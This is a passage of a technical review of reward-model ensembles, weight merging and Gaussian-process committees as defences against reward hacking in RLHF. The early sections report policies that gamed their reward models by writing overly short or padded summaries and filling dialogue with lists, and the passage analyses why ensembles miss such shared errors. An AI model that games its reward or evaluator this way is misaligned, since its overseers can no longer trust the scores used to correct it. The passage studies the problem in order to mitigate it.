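Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point, which creates more opportunity for reward hacking. With 770-million-parameter reward models on Reddit summaries, weakening the KL penalty by reducing its weight β from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score from 1.51 to 1.43 for policies trained on a single reward model, and from 1.66 to 1.56 for those trained on an ensemble from one pretraining run. With an ensemble from five pretraining runs, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04. But different pretraining seeds did not always prevent hacking. With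 220-million-parameter members, the weaker penalty lowered the score from −0.34 to −0.82 even for the more diverse ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter members, it raised the score in all three cases, and the two kinds of ensemble ended with almost the same score, 2.36 and 2.37.

The larger T5 model was an imperfect judge because it had learned from the same comparisons as the models it was evaluating. Eisenstein and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the reward-model training data, to judge the results for the largest size. Its judgements showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the T5 scores had. They also confirmed that single reward models did significantly worse than ensembles in best-of-n on both Reddit summaries and dialogue. The advantage of varying the pretraining seed was significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

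Shared errors therefore limit what an ensemble can achieve, but they are no reason to prefer a single reward model, which has the same errors plus its own.

### Hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the optimised policies wrote. They used the mean of five separately pretrained members, their most diverse ensemble, and still found several kinds of reward hacking.

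On the news task, the policy learned to write very short summaries and leave out numbers. A summary that claims less is less likely to contradict the article. The policy also did this with each of the five ensemble members on its own, which may be why ensembles brought little improvement on this task and the choice of seeds hardly mattered.

Reddit summaries, by contrast, doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and reinforcement learning pushed both to extremes.

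In the dialogue training comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, they made up about 50% of responses for the ensemble and for three of its five members. This is weaker evidence of an error shared by all members than the other two cases, because the remaining two members did not show the same rise. Taking the minimum instead of the mean might have prevented this hack, although the team found that rule worse overall.

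### Why members agree where they are wrong

A simple decomposition separates the errors that an ensemble can detect from those it cannot. Write the score that member i gives to a response as

Rᵢ = r* + b + eᵢ,

where r* is the true reward, b is an error common to all members, and eᵢ is the member's individual error, with mean zero and variance s². If the individual errors are independent, the mean of k members has an error of b plus a random part with variance s²/k. Adding members shrinks the random part and leaves b untouched. The variance between members estimates s², and it stays the same whether b is 0 or 10.

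Shared errors arise when a superficial feature tends to accompany better responses in the training data. Suppose five members have all learned to favor longer summaries, adding an average of 0.010 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between members. For a summary 30 words longer than usual, they add an average of 0.30 points, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the policy then learns to pad its summaries by 300 words, these figures become 3.0 and 0.3. The unearned reward and the disagreement both grow tenfold, so subtracting one standard deviation, as one of the rules in the 2023 tests did, still leaves 2.7 points for padding.

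If nearly all the summaries in the training comparisons are short, few comparisons would contradict this extrapolation. Eisenstein and colleagues explain their results similarly. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where members extrapolate alike. They recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the training data, and cite earlier work on Gaussian processes as an example.

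Different pretraining seeds help because they change which features of a text a model relies on. Part of the shared error b then becomes individual error, which averaging reduces and the variance can reveal. Different seeds cannot remove a bias in the labels, since every member still learns from the same ones. They also require a lot of compute, because each member needs its own pretraining run. The team released its 15 pretrained models for reuse, but these are small by current standards. Designs that need less compute make the members share more.

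### Ten heads on one backbone

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built an ensemble whose members share almost everything. They first trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the language model, attached nine more linear reward heads, each with only 2,048 weights, and trained all ten heads on the same comparisons. The first stage took 51 hours on four graphics processors, and the second took seven hours.

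All ten heads take the same embedding of a response as input, so they share any misleading feature that the backbone learned in the first stage. Their disagreement mostly measures sensitivity to optimisation. The log loss is convex for a linear head on fixed embeddings, so it has no separate local minima where different heads could end up. If training ran to convergence, the heads would agree about every direction in the embedding space that the comparisons cover. But these heads trained for only half a pass at a low learning rate, so some of their disagreement probably comes from their random initial weights.

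The variance across the ten heads is a poor measure of gaps in the data. A different sample of comparisons might have shifted all the heads together, and this ensemble gives no estimate of that shift. The exception is a direction in the embedding space that no comparison covers. Plain gradient descent leaves each head's initial weights in that direction unchanged, so the heads disagree there. But few such directions are likely to remain when there are far more comparisons than dimensions, and the embedding of a new topic may not point along any of them.

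In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, which they have since rewritten, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) acknowledge that this design isolates variability due to the reward model from variability due to the data. They measured the variance between heads on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. For the preferred responses, the category averages ranged from 4.2 to 5.6, on a reward scale from 1 to 20. Much of this variance came from constants that cancel when comparing two responses. The variance of the difference in reward averaged 2.37 for chat, 1.56 for safety and only 0.09 for reasoning. The heads therefore agreed closely on reasoning, but they would agree just as closely if they all relied on the same faulty feature.

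To use the variance in training, the 2025 paper multiplies the KL penalty on each response by the variance σ² of its score. The policy then maximises the average of

R − σ² log(π/π₀),

which makes it costlier to raise the probability of a response whose reward is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this objective and 80 with ordinary PPO, using the mean of the ten heads as the reward, and evaluated them with a larger reward model. The average gold score was about the same, 0.34 against 0.31, but the variance-aware policies varied much less. Only 5% of them ended below the starting model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. (The same paper's tests on larger language models used prompted models as judges instead of an ensemble.)

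A stronger KL penalty might account for part of this gain in reliability. In the objective as stated in the paper, ordinary PPO gave the penalty a weight of 1, whereas the variances on RewardBench were mostly around 4. A fair control would raise the ordinary penalty to the same average strength.

The rewritten paper uses twenty heads and trains them together with the backbone on 9,691 human comparisons. One head supplies the reward R, and the other nineteen supply the variance σ². The new objective is (R − c)/σ², where c is an average reward weighted towards the more certain scores. Dividing by the variance pulls uncertain rewards towards zero, so they influence the policy less in either direction. Banerjee and colleagues compared this with ordinary PPO and with the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues, and counted how often the policy finished with a lower gold reward model score than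 it started with. The table gives the results for policies within a KL divergence of 8.

| Language model | Ordinary PPO | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Division by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The improvement on the larger model is striking, but the measure records only whether a policy got worse, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. All three methods also took their reward from a single head, so the comparison leaves out the mean of all twenty heads, even though averaging accounted for most of the benefit of ensembles in earlier tests.

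The method also needs enough members to estimate the variance. In simulations with known true rewards, ignoring uncertainty made the policy worse than its starting point in 3.4% of cases. Dividing by a variance estimated from five members reduced the share to 2.3%, but with three members the share rose to 5.2%.

Those simulations, like the theory in both papers, assume that the observed reward is the true reward plus zero-mean Gaussian noise, which means b is zero in the decomposition above. The theoretical guarantee therefore does not cover a response that all twenty heads overrate.

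## Training members on separate parts of the data

The heads in Banerjee and colleagues' ensembles share a backbone and are trained on the same comparisons, so their disagreement can't measure how the scores would change with a different sample of comparisons. Training each member on its own part of the data could make this measurable. It is also the obvious way to build an ensemble when the comparisons can't all go to one machine. Coste and colleagues decided against splitting the data in 2023 because members trained on less data are less accurate.

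### Five heads, a fifth of the data each

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained a Bayesian Reward Model Ensemble, which has five reward heads on one shared language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They shuffled the comparisons and assigned each one to a random head, so each head learned from 20% of them. The two public datasets hold about half a million comparisons, so each head got roughly 100,000. For each response, a head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the reward is a random draw from the Gaussian distribution with those parameters.

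Training has two stages. First, an ordinary single-head reward model learns from the comparisons with the usual log loss. Let p be the probability this model assigns to response y beating response y′. In the second stage, the head that receives the pair learns by squared error to give y the reward α(p − ½) and y′ the reward α(½ − p), where α is a fixed scale. With p = 0.8 and α = 10, the targets are 3 and −3. The two targets always sum to zero, which keeps the heads centred and their scores comparable.

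But the targets don't depend on the label, so reversing a pair's label before the second stage would leave both of its targets unchanged. The heads learn to copy the stage-one model, each on a different fifth of the pairs. If that model overrates a certain kind of response, its targets for those responses will be too high for every head. The split therefore gives the heads different texts, but label errors still affect all five through the stage-one model.

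When the ensemble scores a response, the mean from the head with the smallest σ becomes the "nominal" reward, its best single guess. Yan and colleagues argue that σ shrinks as a head trains, so a small σ indicates confidence. For a target t, the expected squared error is

(μ − t)² + σ²,

and the second term pushes σ towards zero for every response, however badly μ fits. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, a paper with several of the same researchers, reached this conclusion about a closely related loss, and found that σ fell to around 0.01 in practice. They interpret it as a measure of how familiar the input is. Even if that is right, a random split gives all five heads about the same experience of every topic, so chance may largely decide which one has the smallest σ. The nominal head was slightly more accurate than an ordinary reward model on held-out comparisons,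 at 75.6% against 74.5%.

The policy then maximises a weighted sum of two objectives:

J(π) = w · J_nominal(π) + (1 − w) · minᵢ Jᵢ(π).

Each J is an expected reward minus the KL penalty, computed with the nominal reward or with the rewards from head i. As written, the formula selects the head that rates the whole policy lowest. However, Yan and colleagues describe choosing the minimum reward in their experiments, the rule Coste and colleagues applied to each response. Taking the minimum for each response is more cautious, because the average of those minimums can't exceed the lowest average reward from any single head.

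The team trained policies with PPO for 800 steps at six values of w and tested them on 16 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the average gain over the starting model on the 15 benchmarks that measure accuracy, calculated from the paper's results. It also gives the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which the starting model scored 33.2%.

| Weight w on the nominal reward | Average gain (percentage points) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
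|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal reward only) | 0.2 | 31.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 33.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 36.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 36.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 35.7 |
| 0 (minimum only) | 1.2 | 35.7 |

Including the minimum helped, but the exact mixture hardly mattered, and the minimum alone did about as well as any combination. The paper reports that w = 0.4 beat the nominal reward by 2.42%, which appears to be a relative gain, since the difference in the table is 1.1 percentage points. GSM8K alone accounts for nearly a third of the gain. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs.

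These benchmarks are also an indirect test of reward hacking. A policy could learn to flatter users without losing any accuracy in arithmetic, and Yan and colleagues did not score the policies with a gold reward model. Nor did they train a version in which every head saw all the data, so the effect of the split itself remains unknown. (The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model study later used this ensemble as a baseline for its learned variances.)

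Yan and colleagues also compared ways of combining the heads. Training on the minimum beat training on the maximum on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The mean fell between the two, and policies trained on it tended to get worse late in training. To imitate a reward model that has no information about a response, they replaced the heads' scores with random numbers. After 200 steps, the policy had deteriorated most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of the random scores, and least with a constant reward. They attribute this to the minimum having a narrower range. But averaging narrows the range more, since the minimum of five independent draws from a standard Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.67, while their mean has one of 0.45.

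### What the disagreement measures

How much the members disagree depends heavily on how the data are distributed among them. The following calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, is exact when an estimate is an average over independent comparisons. It is approximately right for estimators whose error becomes Gaussian with a variance inversely proportional to the amount of data. A reward head fitted to fixed embeddings behaves this way when it has plenty of comparisons, but a fully fine-tuned language model may not.

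Let v be the variance, across datasets of the same size, of an estimate made from all the comparisons. Suppose each member's estimate has variance V, and any two members' estimates have covariance C. Then the expected sample variance between the members is V − C, and the mean of k members' estimates has variance C + (V − C)/k.

If K members train on disjoint parts of the data, each sees a Kth of it, so each member's variance is V = Kv, where v is the variance of a single model trained on everything. The members share no comparisons, so their covariance C is 0. The variance between members is therefore Kv, but the variance of their mean is Kv/K = v, the same as for the single model. Using the standard deviation between members as the uncertainty of the mean overstates it by a factor of √K, or about 2.2 with five parts.

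Gleave and Irving's random weights of 0 or 2 have a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2, which doubles the variance of each member to 2v. Two members weight the same comparisons independently, so their covariance C is v. The variance between them is 2v − v = v, which is about the right size.

Members can also train on large, overlapping random subsamples. If each member sees 90% of the comparisons, its variance V is v/0.9 = 1.11v, where v is the variance of a model trained on all of them. Two members share 81% of the comparisons on average, so their covariance is 0.81v/(0.9 × 0.9) = v. This leaves a variance of only 0.11v between members, so the standard deviation between them is about a third of what it should be.

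| How five members receive the data | Variance between members | Variance of their mean | Standard deviation between members, relative to that of their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data, different random seeds | 0 | v | 0 |
| A random 90% each | 0.11v | 1.02v | 0.33 |
| Random weights of 0 or 2 | v | 1.2v | 0.91 |
| Five disjoint parts | 5v | v | 2.24 |

The table leaves out the variance that random seeds add in every row. In the top row, seeds are the only source of disagreement, and that disagreement may not match v.

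These factors also scale the penalty in μ − λs², where s² is the variance between members. With five disjoint parts, λ = 0.5 has the same effect as λ = 2.5 would with a variance of the correct size, while with 90% subsamples it has the effect of λ = 0.06. Dividing s² by K corrects this for disjoint parts, as it does when computing the standard error of any mean. The minimum has no such parameter to adjust. The lowest of five Gaussian scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, which amounts to 2.6 standard deviations of the mean itself on disjoint parts but only about 0.4 on 90% subsamples. Two ensembles that both use the minimum can therefore differ greatly in how cautious they are.

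Some methods avoid the problem by rescaling. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) trains GPT-2 Medium by direct preference optimisation, with a penalty based on an ensemble's uncertainties. During training, it continually adjusts the penalty to average a chosen percentage of the mean implicit reward, so multiplying all the uncertainties by the same factor has no effect. However, a poorly trained ensemble then produces the same average penalty as a well-trained one, and only differences in uncertainty between responses matter.

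Dividing by K assumes that the split is random. If the parts come from different organisations or periods, the members may also disagree because the annotators wanted different things. More data from the same sources would not remove that disagreement.

The factor of √5 doesn't apply to Yan and colleagues' ensemble either, although its split is random. All five heads start as copies of the same stage-one model, so C is not zero. Different labels would have changed that model and shifted all five heads together. The heads' disagreement doesn't capture this shared shift, so it could well be too small.

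### The cost of small parts

Averaging cancels the extra random error that comes from splitting the data, but not the extra bias. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another with probability 0.8, so the true difference in reward is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A simple estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. With 100 independent labels, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.25 and is too high by about 0.02 on average. With 20 labels, the standard deviation is 0.56 and the bias is 0.09. The mean of five such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25 but is still too high by 0.09 on average.

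In general, the bias of this kind of estimator grows in proportion to K, while the random error of the average stays the same. The bias is negligible only if K is well below the square root of the number of comparisons.

Splitting the data makes members' random errors more independent, but it can also increase the error they share. A neural reward model trained briefly on few comparisons stays close to its pretrained starting point and learns the most common patterns first. If a dataset has fifty comparisons about tax law, splitting it into five parts leaves about ten in each. Every member may then learn nothing specific to tax law and rely on the same general pattern, such as scoring longer answers higher.

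Giving each member less data does less harm when the dataset is large, which is also when splitting is most needed. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so splitting 10,000 comparisons among five members would leave each one near that limit. With half a million comparisons, the loss may be small. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the peak gold reward roughly followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and cutting M from 500,000 to 100,000 lowers that square root by only about 6%.

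Another weakness is that a plain average weights all members equally, even when one was trained on hundreds of comparisons relevant to a response and another on none. The exact rule for combining posteriors weights each member by how much it has learned from its part of the data, and committees of Gaussian processes use a version of this rule.

### How much the members share

Five full copies of a large reward model also need five times the memory of one, whether or not they train on different data. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared full copies with linear heads and adapters on a shared language model. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices to each. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8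 adapter trains about 66,000 weights instead of 16.8 million.

In the table, M is the number of parameters in the language model, L the number in a reward head and A the number in an adapter.

| Design | Parameters for k members | Passes through the language model per response |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | k(M + L) | k |
| Adapters | M + k(L + A) | k |
| Linear heads | M + kL | 1 |

Adapters save memory but not scoring time, because each one changes the model's internal calculations and needs its own pass through the model. Linear heads save both, because they can share one pass and are small. A head for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 weights, so a hundred members would take hardly more memory or time than one.

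Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles with three members, built on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and used the members' mean score as the reward. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses with those of an older model. All the ensembles gave higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n with up to 200 responses, full copies and adapters did best. In PPO, the team could not run full copies because memory had to hold several reward models at once, and adapters did better than linear heads. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, adapters scored 4.35 and linear heads 4.20, with error margins of 0.12 and 0.10, so that difference could be due to chance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean made little difference, which agrees with the later tests of penalised ensembles.

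The adapters did not work on their own, because a language model that has never learned to predict rewards must change more than they allow. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained the whole model with several linear heads on one set of comparisons, then froze the model and trained the adapters and heads on another set. All the members share whatever the model learned in the first stage.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, had better results with linear heads. They trained three heads together with a shared 1.3-billion-parameter language model and used the minimum of the heads' outputs as the reward. Under long PPO training, this ensemble reached gold scores similar to those of an ensemble of three separate models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single reward model. The heads needed one pass over the data,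 while the separate models each had three. Probabilities based on the minimum were miscalibrated, because high-confidence predictions were correct more often than stated. They also suggest that more than three heads might add noise instead of useful diversity.

If five reward heads are each trained on a different part of the data but share a language model trained on all five parts, every head's score depends on every comparison. The arithmetic for disjoint parts then no longer applies to their disagreement. Freezing the shared language model restores the separation, provided that its earlier training did not use the same comparisons. A frozen model would also let several organisations train heads on their own data without pooling it.

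### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) combines an ensemble of reward models into a single model by fine-tuning them from the same pretrained model and averaging their weights. Scoring a response therefore takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. Ramé and colleagues report that, in summarisation experiments, the policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model.

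It isn't obvious that averaging millions of weights should produce a working model. Let θᵢ be the weights of member i, θ̄ their average and dᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ the member's deviation from it. If the deviations are small, the member's score for a response is approximately

R(θᵢ) ≈ R(θ̄) + g · dᵢ + ½ dᵢᵀ H dᵢ,

where g and H are the first and second derivatives of the score at θ̄. The deviations sum to zero, so the middle term disappears when one averages over the members. The mean of their scores therefore equals the merged model's score plus a second-order remainder. For linear heads on the same frozen backbone, H is zero and the two are identical.

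For whole networks, weight averaging relies on the models being fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. One can usually interpolate linearly between the weights of two such models without losing performance. Separately pretrained models generally lack this property, because they may store the same feature in different places. Weight averaging is therefore hard to combine with the different pretraining seeds that made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles more effective.

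Merging also discards the information needed to measure uncertainty. To first order, the variance between members' scores is the average of (g · dᵢ)², where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters and dᵢ is the difference between member i's parameters and their mean, θ̄. The merged model keeps only θ̄. For example, a merged linear head gives a response a score of 2 whether the two original heads scored it 1 and 3 or −8 and 12. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to keep the original members and run them.

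A merged model can still report a variance if each member learned to output one, but merging may not suit such models. Lou and colleagues tested this with reward models that predict ratings for several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and coherence. They used three training methods, trained pairs of models with different random seeds by each method, averaged each pair's weights equally, and measured accuracy on RewardBench. Merging slightly improved models without a variance output and considerably improved those trained with squared error on randomly drawn scores. Accuracy fell for models trained by maximum likelihood, which fits the variance they output to the actual ratings.

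Lou and colleagues suggest that merging adds noise to the weights, and that training on random draws makes a model more tolerant of it. This doesn't explain why the models without a variance output also improved. The models that benefited most had a σ close to zero, so they were nearly deterministic. The test measured only how well the merged models ranked responses, not whether their variances remained meaningful.

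*UMM-RM* combines specialisation with merging. Its reward model starts with eight copies of each selected feed-forward layer, the part of a language model that transforms each token separately. One copy processes every token, and a learned router selects two, four or six of the other seven for each token. The copies therefore divide up the tokens instead of the comparisons. After training, a weighted average merges the copies into one ordinary layer. The copy that processes every token has a fixed weight of 0.75, and the method tunes the other weights on 1,000 of the training comparisons.

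At 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model took about two hours to train, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four hours for an ensemble of four. The merged model scored responses as fast as the ordinary one, while the ensemble took four times as long.

When PPO used an ordinary reward model of this size, the gold score rose and then fell, the usual pattern of reward hacking. With merged models, the gold score peaked higher and fell less. Merged models whose router had used four or six copies per token also generally outperformed ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty, as well as an average of three separately trained models in the style of Ramé and colleagues.

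The differences were smaller when GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies' responses. The version with six copies won 22.0% of comparisons against the ensemble mean and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The version with four copies won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The ordinary reward model was also a weak baseline, agreeing with human preferences on only 44.6% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The gold model was much larger than the models under test but was trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of their errors.

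Merging did not always help, either. With six copies per token, the merged model's gold score reached a higher peak and then fell, while the unmerged version's generally kept rising. The result also depended on the weight of the copy that processes every token. A weight of 0.5 gave the best gold score at the end of training, but with a weight of 0.1 the gold score fell as the reward rose. In practice, a developer would have no gold score with which to detect this decline. A merged model also does not provide the signal available in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, where growing disagreement between members showed that the policy was moving towards responses they could not score reliably.

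## Committees of Gaussian processes

Plain averaging ignores which members were trained on relevant comparisons. A Gaussian process gives a variance with each prediction, and the variance grows with distance from the training data. However, training one Gaussian process on all the data takes time that grows with the cube of the number of data points. A committee avoids this by training a separate Gaussian process, called an expert, on each part of the data and multiplying the experts' predictive distributions.

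### From one Gaussian process to many

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel, a function that sets the prior covariance between the values at any two inputs. Most kernels make it fall with distance, so similar inputs tend to have similar values. Let y be the vector of n noisy measurements, s² the noise variance and C the n × n matrix of prior covariances between the training values. Let c be the vector of their covariances with the new value, and v₀ the new value's prior variance. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction is Gaussian with

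mean = cᵀ(C + s²I)⁻¹y and variance = v₀ − cᵀ(C + s²I)⁻¹c.

In the simplest case, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and there is one exact measurement, y. If the value being predicted has a prior correlation of ρ with the measured value, its predicted mean is ρy and its variance is 1 − ρ². Close to the measurement, ρ is nearly 1, so the variance is nearly 0. Far away, ρ is nearly 0, and the prediction returns to the prior.

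If the data are split into parts of a fixed size, the total computation needed to invert the matrices grows only in proportion to n. In *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, Deisenroth and Ng (2015) fitted the kernel's parameters on a cluster of 64 machines. With 17 million data points split among experts with 128 points each, one step of fitting took about 230 seconds, as long as an undivided Gaussian process needed for 16,000 points. A full training run on a million points took about 20 minutes on a laptop. All the experts share one set of kernel parameters, which makes it harder for any of them to overfit its part of the data.

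### Four ways to multiply predictions

Suppose expert i predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance vᵢ for the same new value. The simplest rule, the product of experts, multiplies the K Gaussian densities. Precisions then add up, and each mean counts in proportion to its precision:

1/v = Σᵢ 1/vᵢ and μ = v · Σᵢ μᵢ/vᵢ.

An expert with relevant data therefore has more influence than one without. But the product counts the prior K times.

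The weighted product raises each density to a power wᵢ:

1/v = Σᵢ wᵢ/vᵢ and μ = v · Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ/vᵢ.

Deisenroth and Ng set every weight to 1/K. This counts the prior only once, but it also averages the evidence across the parts instead of adding it up, so all the parts together count only as much as one average part.

The Bayesian committee machine, which Tresp (2000) introduced in *A Bayesian Committee Machine*, removes the surplus copies of the prior, like the exact rule for combining posteriors:

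1/v = Σᵢ 1/vᵢ − (K − 1)/v₀ and μ = v · Σᵢ μᵢ/vᵢ.

The robust version by Deisenroth and Ng keeps this correction and adds weights:

1/v = Σᵢ wᵢ/vᵢ + (1 − Σᵢ wᵢ)/v₀ and μ = v · Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ/vᵢ, with wᵢ = ½ log(v₀/vᵢ).

The weight is the reduction in entropy from prior to posterior, which measures how much the expert has learned about this value. An expert whose variance still equals the prior variance has zero weight.

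Suppose there are ten experts and the prior variance is 1. Near the data, each expert has one direct measurement of the value with a noise variance of 1, so its posterior variance is 0.5. Far from the data, every expert's variance is still 1.

| Rule | Combined variance near the data | Combined variance far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Product with weights of 1/10 | 0.5 | 1 |
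| Bayesian committee machine | 0.091 | 1 |
| Robust committee machine | 0.22 | 1 |
| One Gaussian process with all the data | 0.091 | 1 |

Near the data, the committee machine adds the ten experts' precisions of 2 and subtracts nine copies of the prior precision, which gives 11, exactly the correct value in this case. The robust version weights each expert by ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35, so its combined precision is only about 4.5.

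For a reward model, the second column matters more, because optimisation moves the policy away from the training data. Suppose a system ranks responses by their mean reward minus two standard deviations. A familiar, mediocre response has a mean of −0.5 and takes its variance from the first column, while a strange response has the prior mean of 0 and takes its variance from the second. Under the committee machine, the familiar response scores −1.1 and the strange one −2. Under the plain product, they score −0.95 and −0.63, so the strange response ranks higher even though no expert has any information about it.

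The error grows with the number of parts. With a hundred experts, the plain product's standard deviation far from the data is 0.1, so the penalty for a completely unfamiliar response is only 0.2. If a developer collected ten times as much data and kept the parts the same size, the reward model would be more confident about topics that none of the data covers.

### When the parts hold the same information

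The committee machine was exact in the example because each part held a separate measurement of the value in question. It assumes that the parts are independent of each other once this value is known. That assumption usually fails when the experts have to extrapolate.

Suppose instead that none of the ten parts contains the new response, but all of them contain enough data to determine the reward of a similar one. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.71, so each expert again has a variance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A Gaussian process trained on all the data would also have a variance of 0.5, because all ten parts provide the same information about the new response. The committee machine still gives 0.091 and the robust version 0.22, so only the weights of 1/10 give the correct variance.

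The committee machine's predicted mean is also wrong. If the similar response has a reward of 2 and a correlation of ρ with the new one, the correct prediction is 2ρ, which never exceeds 2. The committee machine predicts 20ρ/(1 + 9ρ²). At ρ = 0.71 this is 2.6 instead of 1.4, and it peaks at 3.3 when ρ = 1/3, where the correct value is 0.67. The committee therefore gives its highest score to a response well outside the data. Subtracting one standard deviation, as estimated by the committee, still leaves 2.7, which is more than the known reward of 2. A policy could exploit this error even if every expert were perfectly accurate. The robust version's prediction peaks at about 2.25.

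Deisenroth and Ng plot a one-dimensional example of this effect, in which the committee machine's mean has a pronounced kink just outside the data and the robust version's mean does not.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression*, deal with shared information by giving all the experts one part in common. They draw a random subset of the data and train a "communication expert" on it, with mean μ_c and variance v_c. Each remaining expert trains on its own part plus this subset, and predicts μ₊ᵢ and v₊ᵢ. The combination then removes surplus copies of the communication expert's prediction instead of the prior:

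1/v = Σᵢ wᵢ/v₊ᵢ − (Σᵢ wᵢ − 1)/v_c

μ = v · [Σᵢ wᵢμ₊ᵢ/v₊ᵢ − (Σᵢ wᵢ − 1)μ_c/v_c].

The sums run over the K − 1 remaining experts. The first has a weight of 1 because adding one part to the shared subset requires no independence assumption. Each of the others has a weight of ½ log(v_c/v₊ᵢ), so it contributes only if its own part reduced the uncertainty.

In the extrapolation example, the communication expert has a variance of 0.5 and no other part improves on it, so all the weights except the first are zero, and both the mean and the variance are correct. With ten separate measurements, the rule gives a variance of 0.22, which is cautious but not misleading. However, every expert has twice as much data, so factorising its matrix takes eight times as long. The shared subset also has to be copied to every machine, which may not be possible if several organisations hold comparisons that they can't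 pool.

### Does the committee converge to the right answer?

Liu and colleagues studied the limit in which the numbers of data points and experts both grow without bound, and the size of each part grows at least about as fast as the number of parts. In this limit, a consistent method should converge to the true mean and noise variance. They compared random parts with clustered parts, in which each expert receives neighbouring data points.

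| Rule | Random parts | Clustered parts |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Correct mean, variance falls to zero | Variance falls to zero |
| Product with equal weights | Correct mean and variance | Variance too large |
| Original and robust committee machines | Mean too large, variance falls to zero | Variance falls to zero |
| Generalised robust version | Correct mean and variance | Correct mean and variance |

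The result for the generalised version requires the shared subset to be random, while the other parts may be of either kind.

Some of these failures come from what the experts predict. Liu and colleagues combine predictions of a new noisy measurement, whose variance can't fall below that of the noise. Multiplying these predictions wrongly treats the noise as if more experts could average it away. Deisenroth and Ng combine predictions of the underlying function, whose variance should go to zero in the limit. A reward model should do the same, since its purpose is to estimate the reward, not the next annotator's label. If the data is also split at random, the mean is no longer inflated in the limit either. The variance is still too small for a finite amount of data, as in the extrapolation example.

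Even without noise, the simpler rules have no general guarantee. Liu and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Didier Rullière and colleagues that the combined variance can stay above zero when the data points fill the whole input space.

### Tests on large datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on 450,000 songs split among 720 experts and on 1.8 million points of electricity data split among 2,880, using clustering to form the parts. In the table, an error of 1 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. The log loss also depends on the predicted variances, and a negative value means the method beat a trivial model that always predicts the overall mean and variance.

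| Method | Songs: error | Songs: log loss | Electricity: error | Electricity: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 0.85 | 329 | 0.163 | 1,040 |
| Product with equal weights | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.163 | 24.9 |
| Bayesian committee machine | 2.69 | 157 | 0.0073 | 51.1 |
| Robust committee machine | 1.34 | 24.9 | 0.0027 | 85.7 |
| Generalised robust version | 0.73 | −0.16 | 0.0024 | −1.32 |
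| Inducing points | 0.79 | −0.19 | 0.0042 | −1.14 |

Accuracy alone can be misleading. On the electricity data, the robust committee machine's predictions were almost as accurate as those of the best method, but its log loss was far worse than the trivial model's because its error bars were much too narrow. The song data lie in dense clusters with sparse regions between them, and both older committee machines had errors above 1 on them, as one would expect if they inflate the mean when they extrapolate. The generalised version was the only committee with a negative log loss on both datasets. The method in the last row, which summarises the data with a small set of inducing points instead of using a committee, did about as well.

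The weighted product's log loss of 24.9 on the electricity data doesn't fit the theory, which predicts error bars that are too wide. The error is only 0.163, so the log loss can be that high only if the variances of at least some predictions are far too small.

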